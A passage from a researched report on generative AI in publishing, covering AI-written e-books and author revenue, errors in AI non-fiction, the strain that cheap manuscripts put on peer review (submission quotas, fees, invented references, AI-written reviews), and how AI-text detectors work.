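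The team's better evidence comes from comparing books over the same sales period, from pre-orders to day 90. Among books that sold at least one copy, average revenue was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genre groups. Among novels without AI text, it was lower in seven of eight, and low-selling AI books can't explain that drop because this average excludes them. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per human-written novel rose by 35%. AI text reached that group last and to the smallest extent, as we would expect if AI books caused the losses elsewhere.

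This is suggestive, but eight groups of genres are very few, and they differ in many other ways. A growing taste for fantasy would produce the same exception. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell in 2025. The team calls its comparisons "associational", meaning that two things moved together but one may not have caused the other. Rogelberg (2026) went further in the Fortune article *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, writing that AI books were coming at the expense of human authors' pay.

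The team also reports that human-written novels hold about 88% of the top sales ranks where AI books are scarcest and about 63% where they are most common. Some of that drop would be expected by chance, because the more AI books there are in a genre, the more top places they would take. "Top" here means the 25 best-ranked novels in the sample, not the 25 best-ranked on Amazon.

### More choice for readers, less money per author

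The two conclusions are compatible because a single sale can benefit a reader and hurt another author. With σ at 0.443, the model behind the 7% gain implies that about 44 of every 100 readers of AI books would otherwise have read a different new book. So without the AI books of 2025, that year's human-written books would have had about 6% more readers. Reimers and Waldfogel concluded from charts that the usage of human-written books had stayed roughly constant, but a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in those charts.

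The true loss to human authors could be larger. In the model, the other 56 readers would have done something else, a category that includes reading older novels by human authors. The value of σ also comes from a study that predates AI books, so using it assumes that readers treat them like any other book. The best evidence for settling the dispute would be what readers of AI books would have read instead, which neither study observes.

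Subscriptions make dilution more likely. Kindle Unlimited lets readers borrow as many books as they like for about $12 a month, and they don't pay more when more books are added. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the sales lead of human-written novels over AI novels was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available through the service.

The economists' strongest evidence against harm to authors is that those who were publishing before language models have released more books since 2024. But an author can publish more while earning less per book, and may publish more because of it.

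Research on images was better designed to establish cause. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace for creative goods using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. They found that AI images crowded out the production of other images, while the variety and quality of what was on sale increased. That result supports both sides of the dispute about books, although people may choose stock images very differently from novels.

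The dispute also matters in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors sued Meta for training its models on their books. Meta's defence was fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta but suggested that evidence of dilution could decide such cases, and the plaintiffs had not supplied any. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, offer their study as that kind of evidence. The publisher that supplied their sales data would benefit if courts accepted the study.

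They also measured how much of each bestseller consists of phrases of five or more words that occur in at most five other books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. Among the 50 top-earning novels of each type, such phrases made up 45.0% of the AI novels and 37.7% of the human-written ones. Krass calls this a high degree of copying, but the figure for human-written novels is nearly as high, and the team says its measure can't establish copying from any particular book.

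Conversable Economist's blog post *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) calls the wider choice of books a modest gain if readers can ignore the poor ones with little effort. That is easy with novels but, as the last section explained, hard with health guides.

### Is the non-fiction true?

Nobody seems to have checked the claims in a representative sample of AI-written non-fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only novels. Reimers and Waldfogel included non-fiction but defined quality as whatever leads people to buy a book. By that measure, a travel guide that sent readers to a museum that had closed would still rate well if enough people bought it. The surge has been largest in travel, where errors are easy to make and readers can't spot them from home.

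The nearest thing to an audit is a scan of herbal-remedy books by a company that sells AI-detection software. The Week's *Beware that herbal remedy book in Amazon wishlist* (2025) reports that the company examined samples, descriptions and author biographies. It found that many of the likely AI-written books consisted of very basic recipes and ignored side effects that can be severe for pregnant women and young children. The company did not compare the books' advice with medical evidence, and herbal-remedy books by human authors may ignore side effects too.

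Incident reports show that errors get into print, but not how often. OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026) concerns Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, which contained quotations that ChatGPT and Claude had invented or attributed to the wrong people. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and was working with editors to correct later editions. OECD's *AI-Generated Books Spread Misinformation on Amazon After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025) describes books with false details about the killing of Kirk, an American activist, as well as dangerous mushroom guides. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses AI to write these summaries, so they also need checking.

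There is also indirect evidence from chatbots. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) reports on a BMJ Open study in which researchers rated about half of chatbots' answers to evidence-based health questions as "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. A health guide pasted straight from those chatbots would probably contain similar faults, but the figure isn't an error rate for books, because an author might check the text, use a better model or ask better questions.

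Readers' reviews may be a poor substitute for an audit. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers, mostly non-fiction, and used a language model to score each review for several complaints, from 1 (absent) to 10 (dominant). Complaints about accuracy averaged 2.0, while complaints about thin or poor content averaged 4.4. Readers who disliked these books rarely called them inaccurate, possibly because they couldn't tell.

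Thirty-eight of the reviews (4.4%) seemed to accuse the book of being written by AI, but on closer reading, two of them didn't. A factual error was the main reason for suspicion in only two of the other 36. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so their reviewers were probably using "AI" as an insult for dull prose. Other reviewers had firmer grounds, such as a reader of a guide called *Herbal Synergies* who complained about photos of the wrong plants and an author who didn't exist.

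Suspicion of AI authorship hardly showed in a book's rating or rank. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* had 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, although half of the critical reviews that Dibia collected for it claimed that AI had written it.

An audit of AI-written guides would need a baseline, because bad advice was on sale before them. Zenone, a public health researcher, set out to study cancer misinformation on Amazon after the media reported that books about supposed cures were sold there. To learn whether AI has made non-fiction less reliable, researchers could draw random samples of health or travel guides from before 2023 and from today, remove the authors' names and the dates, and ask specialists to check the main claims in each. If the older guides were just as bad, AI would have increased the number of unreliable guides without making the typical guide worse.

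## How are journals, conferences and preprint servers coping with cheap manuscripts?

A journal's approval means something only if a specialist has read the paper, so even a bad manuscript takes hours of expert time. Language models have made manuscripts easier to write without making them much easier to review. In response, journals, conferences and preprint servers have limited how much an author may submit, charged fees and refused some kinds of paper. Researchers have also proposed ways for reviewers to read less of each paper.

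### What a polished paper used to prove

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes the academic paper as proof of work, evidence that its author put in months of effort. Reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. This shortcut did little harm while good writing took a lot of work. Kostakos argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a reviewing cycle, so reviewers can no longer use length and fluency to tell good research from bad.

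Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that an author does the work of producing a paper once, while every reviewer or reader who wants to know whether its claims hold has to check them again. The work of producing a paper used to deter unreliable ones, and AI has reduced it far more than the work of checking.

Kostakos calls the article a provocation and cites no sources, and the evidence is more mixed than the argument suggests. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) reports that measured writing quality at *Organization Science* fell in both submissions and reviews after ChatGPT appeared. But Minge Xie, speaking on a panel of statistics and medical editors described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026), said that conscientious authors use AI to improve their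 presentation, which makes their papers harder to reject at first sight. Editors may therefore still be able to treat bad writing as a sign of a careless paper, but they can no longer infer much about an author's care from good writing.

### How junk can empty a journal's approval

The sudden collapse in a journal's credibility that Bichler and Gopal predict, mentioned in the first section, follows from three relationships. The first is how long authors wait for a decision:

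*T* = 1 / (*μ* − *N* − *Z*)

Here *μ* is the number of papers reviewers can handle in a given period, *N* is the number of genuine papers that arrive, and *Z* is the number of junk papers that reach reviewers. If a journal's reviewers can handle 100 papers a year and 90 arrive, the wait is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If 98 arrive, the wait is half a year, so 9% more submissions make it five times as long.

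Credibility is the share of approved papers that are genuine:

*γ* = *N* / (*N* + *ψZ*)

*ψ* is the rate at which reviewers approve junk papers divided by the rate at which they approve genuine ones. At 0 they never approve junk, and at 1 they approve both equally often. If *ψ* is 1 and the invented journal has 80 genuine papers, an increase in junk from 10 papers to 18 lowers its credibility only from 89% to 82%.

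An author submits when the benefit of a credible approval outweighs the wait:

*θ* × (*Φ*(*γ*) − *Φ*ₒ) ≥ *τT*

In this condition, *θ* is the author's research ability, *Φ*(*γ*) is the career reward per unit of ability from a journal with credibility *γ*, *Φ*ₒ is the reward from the best alternative, such as posting the paper on a preprint server, and *τ* is what the author loses by waiting. When junk lengthens the queue, some authors go elsewhere. If 30 of the 80 genuine authors leave the invented journal, the queue shortens, but credibility falls to 74%, which gives the remaining authors less reason to stay.

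Bichler and Gopal work through an example, in arbitrary units, in which reviewers approve junk as often as genuine work. With a junk load of 0.1, a journal can keep 0.97 units of genuine submissions, and with a load of 0.4 it can keep 0.73. At a load of about 0.68 it still has 0.29, but with slightly more junk, genuine submissions fall to zero. Removing the extra junk afterwards would not bring the authors back, because they don't want approval from a journal that gets no good submissions.

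Below that limit, the journal in the example is fairly robust. At a junk load of 0.4, it would have to lose about nine-tenths of its genuine submissions before the decline became self-reinforcing. At the limit, it receives more than twice as much junk as genuine work. If reviewers never approved junk, the journal's credibility would stay perfect and the only harm would be delay. Reviewers' mistakes therefore matter as much as the number of papers, and the experiments with planted errors found that reviewers make many.

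"Junk" in this model includes papers that are true but trivial, so a journal's credibility could collapse even if it published nothing false. Bichler and Gopal think the evidence from *Organization Science* suggests that editors rejected much of the recent surge in submissions for lack of contribution rather than for technical errors. If so, a tool that only finds errors would leave most of the extra papers in the queue.

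Recruiting more reviewers would also have a limited effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) compares a reviewing load that grows by a fixed percentage each year with a capacity that grows by a fixed amount, and finds that load always overtakes capacity eventually. If load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years. If load grew by 42% a year, the latest rate at NeurIPS, the same formula gives a delay of about two years.

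### How much of the surge did AI cause?

Submissions to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, according to counts collected by Arbuzov and colleagues. They expect the next International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another machine-learning conference, to receive more than 60,000. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv nearly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, according to an arXiv announcement cited in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026).

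People who run these venues disagree about how much of the growth in submissions is due to AI. ICLR says that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could play a substantial part. The NeurIPS figures fit that view. Submissions grew by about 24% a year from 2021 to 2025. At that rate, NeurIPS would have received about 26,800 in 2026, so only about 4,000 of the 30,709 it did receive reflect faster growth. AI may also have increased submissions in earlier years, so this figure doesn't measure its whole effect.

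Other fields had crowded journals long before language models. Fourie notes that submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled between 1990 and 2012, while their acceptance rate fell from about 15% to about 6%. In the panel of editors that Yan and colleagues describe, Xie thought AI had probably contributed to the growth in submissions at the American Statistical Association's journals. Paul Albert, co-editor-in-chief of *Statistics in Medicine*, had seen more incoherent or unsuitable papers and was rejecting them faster, but couldn't tell whether AI was the cause.

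The best evidence that AI has had a large effect comes from *Organization Science*. Lawford reports that the 42% increase there was concentrated in manuscripts with substantial AI-generated text, and that editors were much more likely to reject those without sending them for review. Similarly, books with AI text accounted for nearly all the growth in new e-books on Amazon. Naito also cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by between 24% and 89%, depending on their field and background. Those authors chose to adopt the tools, so some might have written more anyway.

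ICLR blames part of its problem on who is submitting. It asks authors to review, but about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewer list. Editors rejected a quarter of these papers without review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors did review, though ICLR says many of these papers were excellent. A growing field produces newcomers faster than experts, which would strain reviewing even without AI.

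The shortage affects editors before reviewers. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated business-school journals and identified desk rejection as the first bottleneck. Editors often make this decision from the title, the abstract, the cover letter and a quick look at the introduction, the parts a language model can most easily make presentable. Jiang assumes a journal receives about 600 submissions a year and publishes 50 to 120 articles. If submissions doubled and the journal published no more, its acceptance rate would fall from 8–20% to 4–10%, however good the papers were.

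### Who is writing the reviews?

Some reviewers have responded to the load by having a language model write their reviews. The most cited figure, that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference, is an estimate by Pangram Labs, the company whose detector the two book-market studies used. Naito cites *Nature* for the figure and Ma calls it a study in *Nature*, but *Nature* was reporting Pangram's estimate. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) lists the original as an industry analysis.

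Another detector produced a very different result. *Sem-Detect* (2026) applied its own method and Pangram's EditLens to the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers.

| Detector | Written by AI | Refined with AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true figures, because the reviewers didn't say how they had used AI. Both methods found some use of AI in more than half of the reviews, but they gave different figures for how many reviewers had AI write the whole review, which is what the 21% is supposed to measure.

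Studies of earlier years also suggest that AI-written reviews are becoming more common, but they have similar weaknesses. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained a model on ICLR reviews from 2021 and found that the share of AI reviews rose each year from 2022 to 2025. The model correctly classified all 320 reviews it was trained on, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on later reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls* (2026) lists estimates for 2025 of about 20% at ICLR and 12% at the journal *Nature Communications*.

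Editors also receive such reviews. Albert received one that recommended acceptance, and its format made heavy AI use obvious. The publisher Wiley bans reviewers from giving a manuscript to an AI system or using one to generate a report, though they may use AI to polish their own thoughts. *JAMA* records suspected cases, but one of its associate editors, Yulin Hswen, told the panel that they are hard to prove and hard to punish when reviewers are scarce. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, invites about five people to get two reviews.

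An AI-written review isn't necessarily bad, and a later section covers how accurate such reviews are. But if two reviewers submit reviews written by the same model, the editor has closer to one opinion than two and may not know it.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references. An invented reference in a published paper shows that neither the author nor the reviewers looked it up. Naito, citing *Phantom references* (2026) by Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and by USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented.

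Other fields show a similar rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched all the papers from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found at least one invented reference in nearly 300. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. More than 100 of the affected EMNLP papers were in the main programme or Findings, a companion volume of accepted papers, so the problem was not confined to small workshops.

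Invented references are hard to count. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined papers on computing education and found 464 suspicious references. Manual checks confirmed 30 of these as invented, in 14 papers. One invented reference had a real title and venue, but every author was wrong and the page number was impossible. At the field's main conference, SIGCSE TS, confirmed cases rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One paper at another conference contained seven.

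Automatic counts of untraceable citations can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) withdraws an earlier report by the same team that 17% of citations in a set of AI survey papers couldn't be traced. The team's software had garbled text extracted from PDF files, joining identifiers to the words after them and treating fragments of tables as references, which produced false alarms that looked just like invented citations.

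An invented reference is strong evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't show that the paper's results are false, and a paper with perfect references can still be wrong. It's also one of the easier faults to remove. As more authors check their reference lists with software, invented references will disappear from unreliable papers as well as reliable ones.

### Limits on submissions

Many venues have decided to control the number of papers instead of detecting AI-generated text. In the table, the ICLR rules come from ICLR's announcement, the CVPR figure from Arbuzov and colleagues, the STOC figure from the conference's program committee, and the rest from Lawford.

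| Venue | Limit for each author | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two new submissions a calendar month, with at most three active | 1 October 2026 |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | Three submissions a year, with at most two desk rejections | 1 January 2027 |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions in any 24 months | Already in force |
| ICLR | 20 papers, of which only one may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors | 2027 conference |
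| CVPR, a computer-vision conference | 25 papers | 2027 conference |
| STOC, a theoretical computer science conference | Five papers | 2027 conference |

Moderators can enforce a submission quota without judging the papers. Authors have to choose what to submit, and arXiv hopes they will "curate and submit only their best work". The reasoning is that authors know things about their own papers that a moderator would take hours to find out. Before the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced an annual quota in July 2026, many people submitted four to six papers within a week or two, with no reason to choose among them.

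Lawford cites some evidence that authors can choose well among their own papers. At one major machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. But citations don't measure accuracy, and an author who wants to be published may pick the most exciting manuscript over the most carefully checked one. The quota also doesn't stop an author from submitting a paper that is wrong if it is the only one they have.

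The higher limits affect very few authors. By ICLR's count, its cap of 20 papers would have affected under 0.2% of authors the year before, and nobody had more than 20 accepted. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of reviewing hours, but it also excluded about 6% of the top 3% of papers because productive authors had to drop some good ones. In the same simulation, ICLR's restriction on papers without a qualified reviewer saved only about 4% of the hours.

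Authors can also evade a quota by recruiting co-authors who haven't reached theirs. ICLR expects some established researchers to offer their names on work they didn't do, and asks people to report such arrangements. Its 20-paper limit is partly meant to prevent this on a large scale.

STOC combined its quota with rules that put authors' reputations at risk. Submissions for 2027 are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

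The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions. There might have been even more without the new rules, but a cap on each author can't hold down the total if more authors submit or those below the cap submit more papers. The videos may reveal authors who can't explain their own proofs, though an author can also clearly explain a wrong proof.

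### When does a quota beat a fee?

A journal could also charge for each submission, whether or not it accepts the paper. *California Management Review* introduced submission fees on 1 September 2026, saying that manuscripts had increased sharply and its existing caps were not enough.

Lawford compares fees with quotas in a simple model. Each author has *M* manuscripts, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a quota, everyone submits their best *K*. Under a fee, author *i* submits every manuscript above a personal cutoff *d*ᵢ, which is higher for authors whom the fee deters more. To make the comparison fair, Lawford sets the fee so that reviewers receive the same number of papers on average under both systems. The quota then gives reviewers papers of equal or higher average value if and only if

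Var(*d*) + 2 Cov(*θ*, *d*) ≥ *K*(*M* − *K*) / (*M*²(*M* + 1))

In this formula *θ* is the baseline quality of an author's work. The first term measures how much authors differ in their response to the fee. The second is positive if the fee deters better authors more, which favors the quota, and negative if it deters them less. The right-hand side is the advantage of the fee's flexibility, since an author with four excellent manuscripts can pay to submit all four.

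Suppose every author has ten manuscripts and the quota is two. The right-hand side is then about 0.015. The table compares the quota with a fee that affects everyone equally, and with a fee that gives half the authors a cutoff of 0.65 and the other half a cutoff of 0.95. Baseline quality is the same for everyone.

| System | Average submissions from less deterred authors | Average submissions from more deterred authors | Average value of submitted papers |
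|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of two | 2 | 2 | 0.864 |
| Fee, same effect on everyone | 2 | 2 | 0.900 |
| Fee, different effects | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.844 |

The fee does better than the quota when all authors respond to it in the same way. It does worse in the last row because the less deterred authors submit their third and fourth choices, while the others hold back better manuscripts. A fee also relies on authors to judge what a submission is worth, and Lawford cites a survey suggesting that they judge badly. Authors at a major computer science conference typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 25%. Under a quota, authors only have to rank their own papers.

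If AI gives each author 20 manuscripts of the same average quality instead of ten, the average value of the best two rises from 0.864 to 0.929. Lawford doesn't claim that AI improves research, and the extra manuscripts may well be worse. In the model, "value" is whatever authors rank their papers by, so a system can score well on it without making the papers more accurate. A fee would have to keep rising as manuscripts multiplied, until some authors stopped submitting altogether. A later section considers which authors those would be.

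Most existing submission fees are probably too small to screen out many manuscripts. Fourie reports that only 118 of the 600 highest-ranked economics journals charge for submission, with a median fee of $125. Such fees are about 1% of a central estimate of what an acceptance is worth to an author, so submitting is worth the fee for anyone with more than about a 1% chance of acceptance. Most authors think their chances are far better.

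### Refusing some papers outright

In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless they had already passed peer review. According to Ma, arXiv said it did this because AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. The Decoder reports that arXiv said the rule wasn't technically new, since it had never officially accepted these papers and moderators had allowed them at their discretion. arXiv may extend the restriction to other fields if they see a similar surge of these papers.

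The rule spares arXiv's volunteer moderators from judging a kind of paper that AI can produce without running an experiment. But it passes that work to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers themselves. It doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, so an author with an AI system that can run simple experiments can still post the results. It also excludes careful surveys until a journal or conference has time to review them.

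Under a rule arXiv added in 2026, authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked output from a language model, CERN Courier (2026) reports. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include citations to papers that don't exist and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

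This standard protects authors from suspicion based only on their style, an important protection because detectors disagree so much. But authors can escape punishment by deleting the obvious traces that arXiv relies on. One critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce the policy at scale, and noted that arXiv's mission is to share papers quickly and freely rather than to check their quality.

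### Reading less of each paper

Arbuzov and colleagues would leave authors free to submit and change how conferences read. Their proposal, which they call a staged funnel, replaces today's six expert hours per paper with a system that spends full reviews only on papers that have a good chance. For every 1,000 submissions it would work like this:

| Stage | Papers in | Papers out | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
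| An AI checks form and basic soundness | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Authors of other papers rank short summaries | 800 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Three people review each finalist in full | 300 | 245 | 1,800 |

That is 3.4 hours per submission. An AI system drafts each summary under four fixed headings: the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence for it. The authors then correct and approve it. Each reader ranks ten summaries, which takes about an hour, and 20 different readers rank each paper. Conferences could leave out the AI check, but the time would then rise to 3.8 hours. Counting the half hour that authors spend on each summary would bring the 3.4 hours to 3.9.

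If submissions kept growing by 42% a year, a cut from 6 hours to 3.4 would by itself delay the problem by only about a year and a half. So the proposal also requires each submission to name one author who must read for the conference, which makes the number of readers grow with the number of papers. Unlike ICLR, it accepts readers without a publication record. That guarantees enough readers, but nobody has tested whether they would judge papers as well as today's reviewers.

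In the simulation, the funnel accepts 95.5% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today. This result assumes that each new kind of judgement is as accurate as a full review is now, but Arbuzov and colleagues found that the funnel kept its lead when they made large changes to their assumptions. They use "quality" to mean whatever readers' judgements have in common. Readers of a summary see a claimed result and a description of the evidence, so they can judge whether the result would matter if it were true. People fully check only the 300 finalists, and the other papers get no written review.

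Kostakos would go further and have people judge only a 1,500-word brief. Software would check an appendix of unlimited length by recalculating the statistics, rerunning the code and querying the data again. A persuasive brief with an unsound appendix would fail. This could be a stronger check than a tired reviewer reading the methods section, but Kostakos leaves open who would audit the software. Ma suggests that authors supply a "blueprint", a map linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that reviewers don't have to reconstruct the argument from prose. The author would make it once, and it would save every later reader time. A model could probably produce a plausible blueprint too, but a false link should be easier to find there than in prose.

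### What to do with papers that nobody has time to read

A journal that can't review every submission could reject the unread papers or let software decide on them. Fourie compares the two policies, assuming that readers can't tell which approved papers an expert reviewed. In the main example, experts review one paper in four and make no mistakes, while the software approves 75% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones. Fourie measures the value of approval as the difference in average quality between approved and unapproved papers. The table gives the model's results for two pools of submissions.

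| Good papers among submissions | Unread papers | Good papers among approved | Good papers among unapproved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Rejected | 100% | 24% | 76 points |
| 30% | Screened by software | 70% | 9% | 61 points |
| 60% | Rejected | 100% | 53% | 47 points |
| 60% | Screened by software | 89% | 25% | 64 points |

Rejecting unread papers always gives the more reliable set of approved papers. But when good papers are common, this policy also rejects many of them, so a missing approval is only weak evidence against a paper, and an approval is worth less to its author. In this example, the software makes approval more valuable once good papers exceed 41% of submissions. A journal that wants to attract authors and a reader who wants true papers may therefore prefer different policies.

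Real experts make mistakes, so approved papers would be less reliable under either policy than they appear in the table. The software's performance would also change once authors could use it. They could run it before submitting and fix whatever it flagged without changing the underlying research. Fourie shows that if repairs take little enough effort, every paper the software checks will pass.

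## Can publishers and shops tell whether a person wrote a book?

Most people can't tell a machine's prose from a novelist's, at least in short excerpts. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Edinburgh Napier University cut twelve detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into pieces of about 100 words and had an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rewrite each piece. Then 119 people looked at five pairs each, with 90 seconds to decide which version was the original. They were right in 297 of 595 cases (49.9%), no better than chance. *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about that year's publishing disputes, reports the experiment. An editor has a whole manuscript and more than 90 seconds, so the result doesn't prove that editors can't tell either, although the post treats it as proof. Practice may also help. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found in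 2025 that people who often use language models for writing were very good at spotting AI-written articles.

Still, few publishers would cancel a contract on an editor's hunch alone. Publishers and shops can also ask the author, limit how many books one person may publish, run detection software, or rely on a certificate.

### Asking the author

A publisher can add a promise about AI to the warranties that authors already sign. But no publisher independently verifies an author's warranties before signing, according to the *Human Authored FAQ* from the Authors Guild, the main professional association for American writers.

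Such a promise can fail even when the author and the publisher both want it kept. Tor, a fantasy publisher, withdrew the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* by Ilona Andrews after confirming that the art involved generative AI. Both the author's contract and the art contract banned it, according to *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) from Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software and runs a news page about publishing. Two artists had raised concerns in Instagram comments. Andrews now plans to request the project files for all commissioned art.

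Amazon uses a form to ask whether a book contains AI-generated material. Publishers Weekly reported in September 2023 that anyone publishing through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) would have to declare AI-generated text, images or translations. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived copies of the rule with the current page and found the same wording, although a trade newsletter had claimed that Amazon tightened the rule in 2026.

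Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* define text as "AI-generated" if a tool created the actual wording, even if the author edited it substantially afterwards. Text is "AI-assisted" if the author wrote it and used a tool to refine or correct it. Authors must declare AI-generated text but not AI-assisted text. So a writer who has a model polish a rough chapter sentence by sentence probably doesn't have to declare it, while one who rewrites a model's draft from top to bottom does. The two finished chapters might look much alike, and only the writer knows whether the first draft came from a person or a model.

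Authors also disclose AI text to Amazon, not to the reader. Chakrabarty and colleagues detected some AI text in 37% of the 14,419 genre novels they studied, but none of the books included a statement about whether it contained any. The number of authors who had disclosed AI text to Amazon isn't public. Amazon says it enforces its guidelines with automated systems and human reviewers, and may ask for more information about a book before selling it.

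Authors have reasons not to disclose AI use. A romance writer known as Coral Hart, who told *The Guardian* that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises others not to disclose it, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). A memoirist who works with Anthropic's model Claude wrote in Fortune (2026) about not entering one book award because it barred AI-generated work. Another award's judges read the book with its disclosure and gave it a medal. An author who conceals AI use can enter both competitions and is worse off only if someone finds out.

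### Limiting how many books one person can publish

Amazon's second check, a limit on new titles, doesn't depend on authors' honesty. In September 2023 Amazon set the limit at three a day, a number it confirmed to the Authors Guild (2023). It said then that it had seen no spike in publishing and that very few publishers would notice the change. In 2025 it lowered the limit to ten titles. Since 21 September 2026 the limit has been two new titles per format per week, according to *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026), which quotes Amazon's announcement. An author can therefore bring out two books a week, each as an e-book, a paperback and a hardback. Amazon KDP's permanent help page, *Create a Book*, confirms that there is a limit and that authors can ask for an exception, but gives no number.

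A cap of two e-books a week still allows 104 a year. Hart's 370 novels average nearly four a week, so the cap would roughly halve her output if she published everything through one account. It would hardly affect the total number of new e-books, because about 35,000 accounts publishing at the maximum rate could supply all 300,000 that Amazon was receiving each month in late 2025.

A publishing cap also doesn't separate machine-written books from human-written ones. Without an exception, a novelist who has recovered the rights to 40 out-of-print books would need 20 weeks to reissue them, while someone who publishes one chatbot-written diet book a month would never reach the limit.

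Rakuten Kobo, a rival e-book shop, went back to selecting which books it sells. Its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, said the company turned down 45% of the titles people tried to upload, and described the policy as putting writers first. Refusing so many gives Kobo's staff more time for human authors, but the figure doesn't show how many of the refused books people had written themselves.

### How a detector works

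Software can pick up differences that readers miss. In the detective-novel study, several simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, sorted between 93% and 98% of the test excerpts correctly using only the words in each excerpt. The most accurate was designed to let people see which words it relied on. Where Christie or Sayers had written "said", GPT-4.1 often used "remarked" or "responded", and it replaced plain adjectives such as "good" with fancier ones. By the researchers' measure, its vocabulary was about 22% more varied than the novelists'.

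Those classifiers had an easy task. All the human writing came from two authors of the same period, and all the machine writing came from one model following one instruction, so a classifier might do well by recognizing prose from between the wars. It could do much worse on the work of a living novelist or a newer model.

Pangram, the detector behind both studies of the book market, is trained on more varied material. Its developers have a language model write a counterpart to each piece of human writing, on the same subject and of similar length, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. They then run the network on a large stock of human writing, produce counterparts for the pieces it wrongly flags, and train it again. This second round trains it not to flag the human writing that looks most like a machine's.

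Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago, compared Pangram with two other commercial detectors and an open-source one in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), using texts of several genres and lengths. Pangram almost never misclassified human or AI text. It was the only one of the four that could limit false positives to 0.5% of human texts without missing much more AI text.

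Pangram also flagged almost none of Amazon's 2022 e-books, so its false-positive rate must have been very low for books from before language models spread. Writers who read a lot of AI text may since have picked up some of its habits, and a test on old books can't show whether this has raised the false-positive rate.

Detectors are less dependable on text that mixes human and AI writing. Both detectors used on the ICLR reviews found that AI use was common, but their estimates of how many reviews AI had written outright differed widely. A publisher whose contract allows AI for correcting grammar but not for drafting needs to tell these uses apart. Amazon's two categories also depend on how the text was written, while a detector can analyze only the finished wording.

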